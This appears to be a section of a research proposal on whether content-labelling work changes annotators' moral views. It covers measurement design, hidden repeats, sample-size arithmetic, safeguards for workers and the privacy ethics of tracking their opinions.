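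Annotators may also say what they think their employer wants to hear. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *In randomization we trust?*, argue that people's experiences before random assignment can bias a trial in ways that randomisation doesn't fully prevent. In this study, someone who answers forty questions about cruelty and then gets a job judging jokes can probably guess what is being tested, while someone who gets a job checking formats may not. A university should run the surveys on its own website, mix in unrelated questions, and promise that the employer will never see individual answers. At the end, it should ask people what they thought the study was testing. Donations and friends' reports also help, because they are harder to adjust to an employer's wishes than survey ratings.

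Finally, people may come to use a scale differently. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and at first they barely agreed. When two of them later rescored 250 of the texts, their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own old ones. They may have learned to read the texts better, or they may only have come to use the numbers in the same way.

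The survey should include acts unrelated to the labelling work, such as keeping a lost wallet, to help distinguish a change in a rater's views from a change in how she uses the scale. If her score for a cruel joke falls from 70 to 60 and her score for keeping the wallet falls from 80 to 70, she is probably using the numbers differently. If only her score for the joke falls, her view of such jokes is more likely to have changed. Questions without a scale also help, such as which of two acts is worse, or whether she would ask a colleague to stop telling the joke.

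### Anchor items and hidden repeats

The study should also measure changes in the labels, so that researchers can compare them with changes in annotators' views. It could use anchor items, which all annotators judge at fixed points and people outside the study have also judged. It could also use hidden repeats, which are items an annotator has already judged and sees again without warning.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) shows that hidden repeats are useful but can miss a change. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers and marked the ones that annoyed them. They worked in two batches, and in each batch 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers.

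| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Same label both times | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" to another label | 4 | 0 |
| 2026 uses marked annoying, first batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| 2026 uses marked annoying, second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |

The first annotator's changes were balanced, as one would expect from noise. The second annotator made too few changes to "annoying" to tell a trend from chance, but marked nearly twice as many uses as annoying in the second batch, on a different day. The repeats couldn't show this jump because each came from the same batch as its original. To detect a change over six months, researchers need repeats six months apart.

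In the annotator study, the software could show each person 40 hidden repeats a month, 20 from the same week and 20 from their first week on the job. Changes on same-week repeats would measure noise. If changes on the older repeats are more frequent and mostly in one direction, the annotator's labelling has drifted. Drift would be hard to detect in a single person, because someone who changes ten labels would have to change at least nine of them in the same direction before chance became an unlikely explanation. But pooling the results from hundreds of annotators would reveal even a modest trend.

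Repeated items need some disguise so that annotators don't recognise them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had annotators score how similar two AI answers were, reversed the order of the answers in repeated pairs. It also included pairs of identical answers to catch inattentive annotators. Every repeated score was within one point of the original on a five-point scale.

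High consistency on repeated items can be misleading. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a project on the grammar of medieval Latin documents, used phrases that happened to recur weeks or months apart to check one annotator's consistency. Its author treats the result as an upper limit, because recurring phrases are the easiest to label consistently. Repeating an insult could also make it seem slightly milder, which is one of the effects a study of annotators' values is meant to measure. Researchers can avoid this by using pairs of jokes that outsiders find equally offensive. Each annotator would judge one joke from each pair in the first week and the other in month six, with the order decided at random.

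### How many people?

To compare two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here, d is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect, and r is the correlation between people's first and later scores. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Without a first score, r is 0, and detecting a d of 0.2 takes 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 people per group.

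A first survey, taken before the work begins, reduces the number of participants needed because it accounts for much of the difference between people that has nothing to do with the work. If answers to the first and final surveys correlate at r = 0.7, the number needed per group falls from 392 to 392 × 0.51, or about 200. If 30% of participants stop answering, the study has to start with 200 / 0.7, or about 286 per group.

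| People per group | d = 0.2 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No first survey | 392 | 1,568 |
| First survey, r = 0.7 | 200 | 800 |
| First survey, r = 0.7, and 30% leave | 286 | 1,143 |
| First survey, r = 0.5, and 30% leave | 420 | 1,680 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people, so looking for a d of 0.1 takes four times as many.

A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, examined 20 health trials in which patients reported their own condition. First and later scores correlated at 0.50 on average, and the correlation fell as more time passed. Moral measures seem somewhat steadier. In *Moralized Rationality*, scores for how much people see relying on evidence as a moral duty correlated at 0.77 over two to four months. The correlation was 0.61 over five weeks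 for the questionnaire on moral concern. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe an earlier experiment on dilemmas in which it was 0.66 over at least eight days. None of these three moral measures was tested over a period close to a year.

It would be safer to plan for r = 0.5 and recruit 420 people per group. Annotators' answers may also be correlated within teams, and with teams of ten, a correlation of just 0.02 would require each group to be 18% larger, or about 496 people. Four groups would then need nearly 2,000 people.

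A year's wages for the 1,500 or so annotators who start at once would come to about $34 million at the median pay that US data workers reported, $15 an hour for 29 hours a week. That is a lot for a university, but a company already hiring annotators would pay most of it anyway. It would also have to pay for the surveys and retainers, and assign jobs at random.

With 200 people left in each group and r = 0.7, the margin of error on d is about 0.14 either way. Even a result of zero would therefore be informative, because it would rule out a change of 0.2, though not one of 0.1.

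### What would the results mean?

Labels and personal answers together can distinguish explanations that look the same in the labels alone.

| Explanation | Labels at work | Personal answers | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Change in both directions, as often within a week as over six months | Move no more than in the neutral group | No difference between groups |
| Shifted threshold | Close calls move in one direction, depending on the recent mix of material | Jokes seem as wrong as before, compared with unrelated acts | No difference between groups |
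| Adoption of the guideline at work | Move towards the assigned guideline | Strict and lenient groups still agree with each other | No difference between groups |
| Changed conviction | Usually move as well | Groups differ on fresh dilemmas, donations and friends' reports | The difference remains |

Suppose all the groups start at 70 out of 100 on how wrong it is to mock someone for a disability. After a year, the neutral group is still at 70, the strict group is at 72 and the lenient group is at 66. The six-point gap between the strict and lenient groups, or 0.3 standard deviations, would be good evidence that people had adopted the guideline they happened to get.

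If the strict and lenient groups had both risen to 76, the guidelines could not explain the rise. The annotators might have learned from the material how such jokes affect people. Their factual beliefs would help show whether they had. If they now think the jokes hurt far more disabled people than they previously thought, their views may have improved. If their factual beliefs are the same, the work may only have drawn their attention to the subject, as judging hateful posts seemed to do in the experiment by Munzert and colleagues.

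Real results will probably be messier, because a person could adopt a guideline on jokes, shift their threshold for insults and give careless answers about both. A change that appeared in the questionnaires but not in donations or friends' reports would also be hard to interpret. People may have changed what they say without changing what they do, or the other measures may be too crude to detect a small effect.

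### Testing safeguards

The same study could test ways to protect annotators' views or the labels they produce:

- Rotation: annotators switch between moral and neutral work every month.
- Accuracy prompts: for one item in ten, the software first asks whether the claims in it are true. This removed the effect of repetition for moderators within a single session, but nobody knows whether it works over months.
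- Two answers: annotators record what the policy requires and, separately, what they think themselves.
- Fresh raters: every month, new people who have never seen the guideline judge the same anchor items.

Rotation also halves the amount of moral labelling. To find out whether the breaks themselves help, researchers would have to compare rotating annotators with people who do the same total amount in one stretch.

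Asking annotators for both the policy's answer and their own could weaken or strengthen the policy's influence on their views. They may feel less need to defend the policy if they can regularly disagree with it. But someone who records the same disagreement fifty times a day might come to accept the policy just to end the dissonance. The private answers would also be useful data, provided that annotators believe nobody will hold their answers against them.

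Fresh raters can show a company that its experienced raters have moved away from the public, though they don't prevent that change. With 100 people in each group, a difference of 60% versus 45% on a single joke would be just large enough to be unlikely by chance, and a set of 50 jokes would reveal much smaller differences. The fresh raters' answers would also show whether the public's views had changed during the year.

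Testing a safeguard takes more people than detecting the problem. If the work shifts views by 0.2 standard deviations and rotation halves this, the difference between annotators with and without rotation is only 0.1. Detecting that difference takes 1,143 people on each side, even with a good first survey. Testing rotation, accuracy prompts and two answers in separate groups, plus one group with no safeguard, would take about 4,570 people. A study needs fewer people if it decides at random, separately for each safeguard, whether each annotator gets it. Half the annotators then have rotation and half don't, whatever other safeguards they have, so the same 2,286 people can test all three. This works well only if the safeguards don't strongly affect one another. It would be sensible to establish first that the work shifts views.

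### What companies could learn from their records

Companies already store millions of labels with dates and worker IDs, so they could learn something without waiting a year. They could compare annotators hired at different times who judged the same items in the same week. Pew did something similar with people who had joined its panel in different years. If labelling gradually makes people more lenient, annotators with a month's experience should be slightly more lenient than new ones, and those with six months' experience more lenient still. The same pattern could appear if stricter annotators quit sooner, so companies should also check whether individual annotators became more lenient over time.

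Companies may already have run some of the needed experiments by accident. If the software assigns work more or less at random, some annotators will have spent a month on vicious posts while others saw milder ones, and the company can compare how the two groups label the next ordinary items. If two offices switched to a new guideline three months apart, the later office can serve as a comparison group during those three months. Items that happened to come up twice can serve as hidden repeats.

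Researchers have rarely looked for such patterns. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) points to NaijaSenti, a collection of labelled posts in Nigerian languages. Agreement between its annotators visibly declined from batch to batch in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, but the researchers who reported this in 2022 did not investigate why. The annotators may have become tired, or the later posts may have been harder to label.

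Old labelling records can't show whether anyone's convictions changed, but checking them is a cheap way to decide where a full study is worth the money. If annotators with two years' experience label jokes the same way new ones do, there is little drift in the labels for a model to learn, even if the annotators' own opinions have changed.

### Tracking workers' morals

A full study would record what thousands of workers think is right and wrong, how much they give to charity and what their friends say about them. An employer could use these records to get rid of people who object to a guideline, or to hire those who adopt one fastest. Even average scores can reveal an individual's views if a team has only four members.

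A study of annotators should protect its participants at least as well as ordinary opinion research does. The Norwegian Citizen Panel, for example, asks random samples of the population about subjects such as immigration. According to *Norwegian citizens’ responses to influxes of asylum seekers*, its participants give written consent, and the panel follows European data protection law and has formally assessed the risks to their data. Those participants can stop answering without losing anything, but an annotator who needs the job may agree to a study because refusing seems risky.

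The company should therefore make its job offer before anyone mentions the study, and it should never learn who refused to take part. The university should hold the data, store names separately from answers, and give the company only averages for large groups. A contract should forbid the company from asking for more or blocking publication of results it dislikes. Participants should be able to withdraw and have their answers deleted. Friends and relatives also need to consent, and the university shouldn't show their answers to participants.

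It is hard to tell annotators the full purpose of the study without influencing their answers. The researchers could truthfully say that they are studying how people's opinions develop during their first year in a job, and that some of the work may affect those opinions. They can wait until the end to say which opinions they expected to change and in which direction.

Random assignment also limits what the study can include. Researchers could defensibly assign people at random to label jokes and insults if they applied for a job that involves such material and can switch to neutral work at any time, but not to label videos of child abuse. To study moderators who do that work, researchers would have to recruit volunteers who had already chosen it, survey them before they start and compare them with similar people in other jobs. Any difference would then be harder to attribute to the work,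 because people who choose that job may differ from those who don't.
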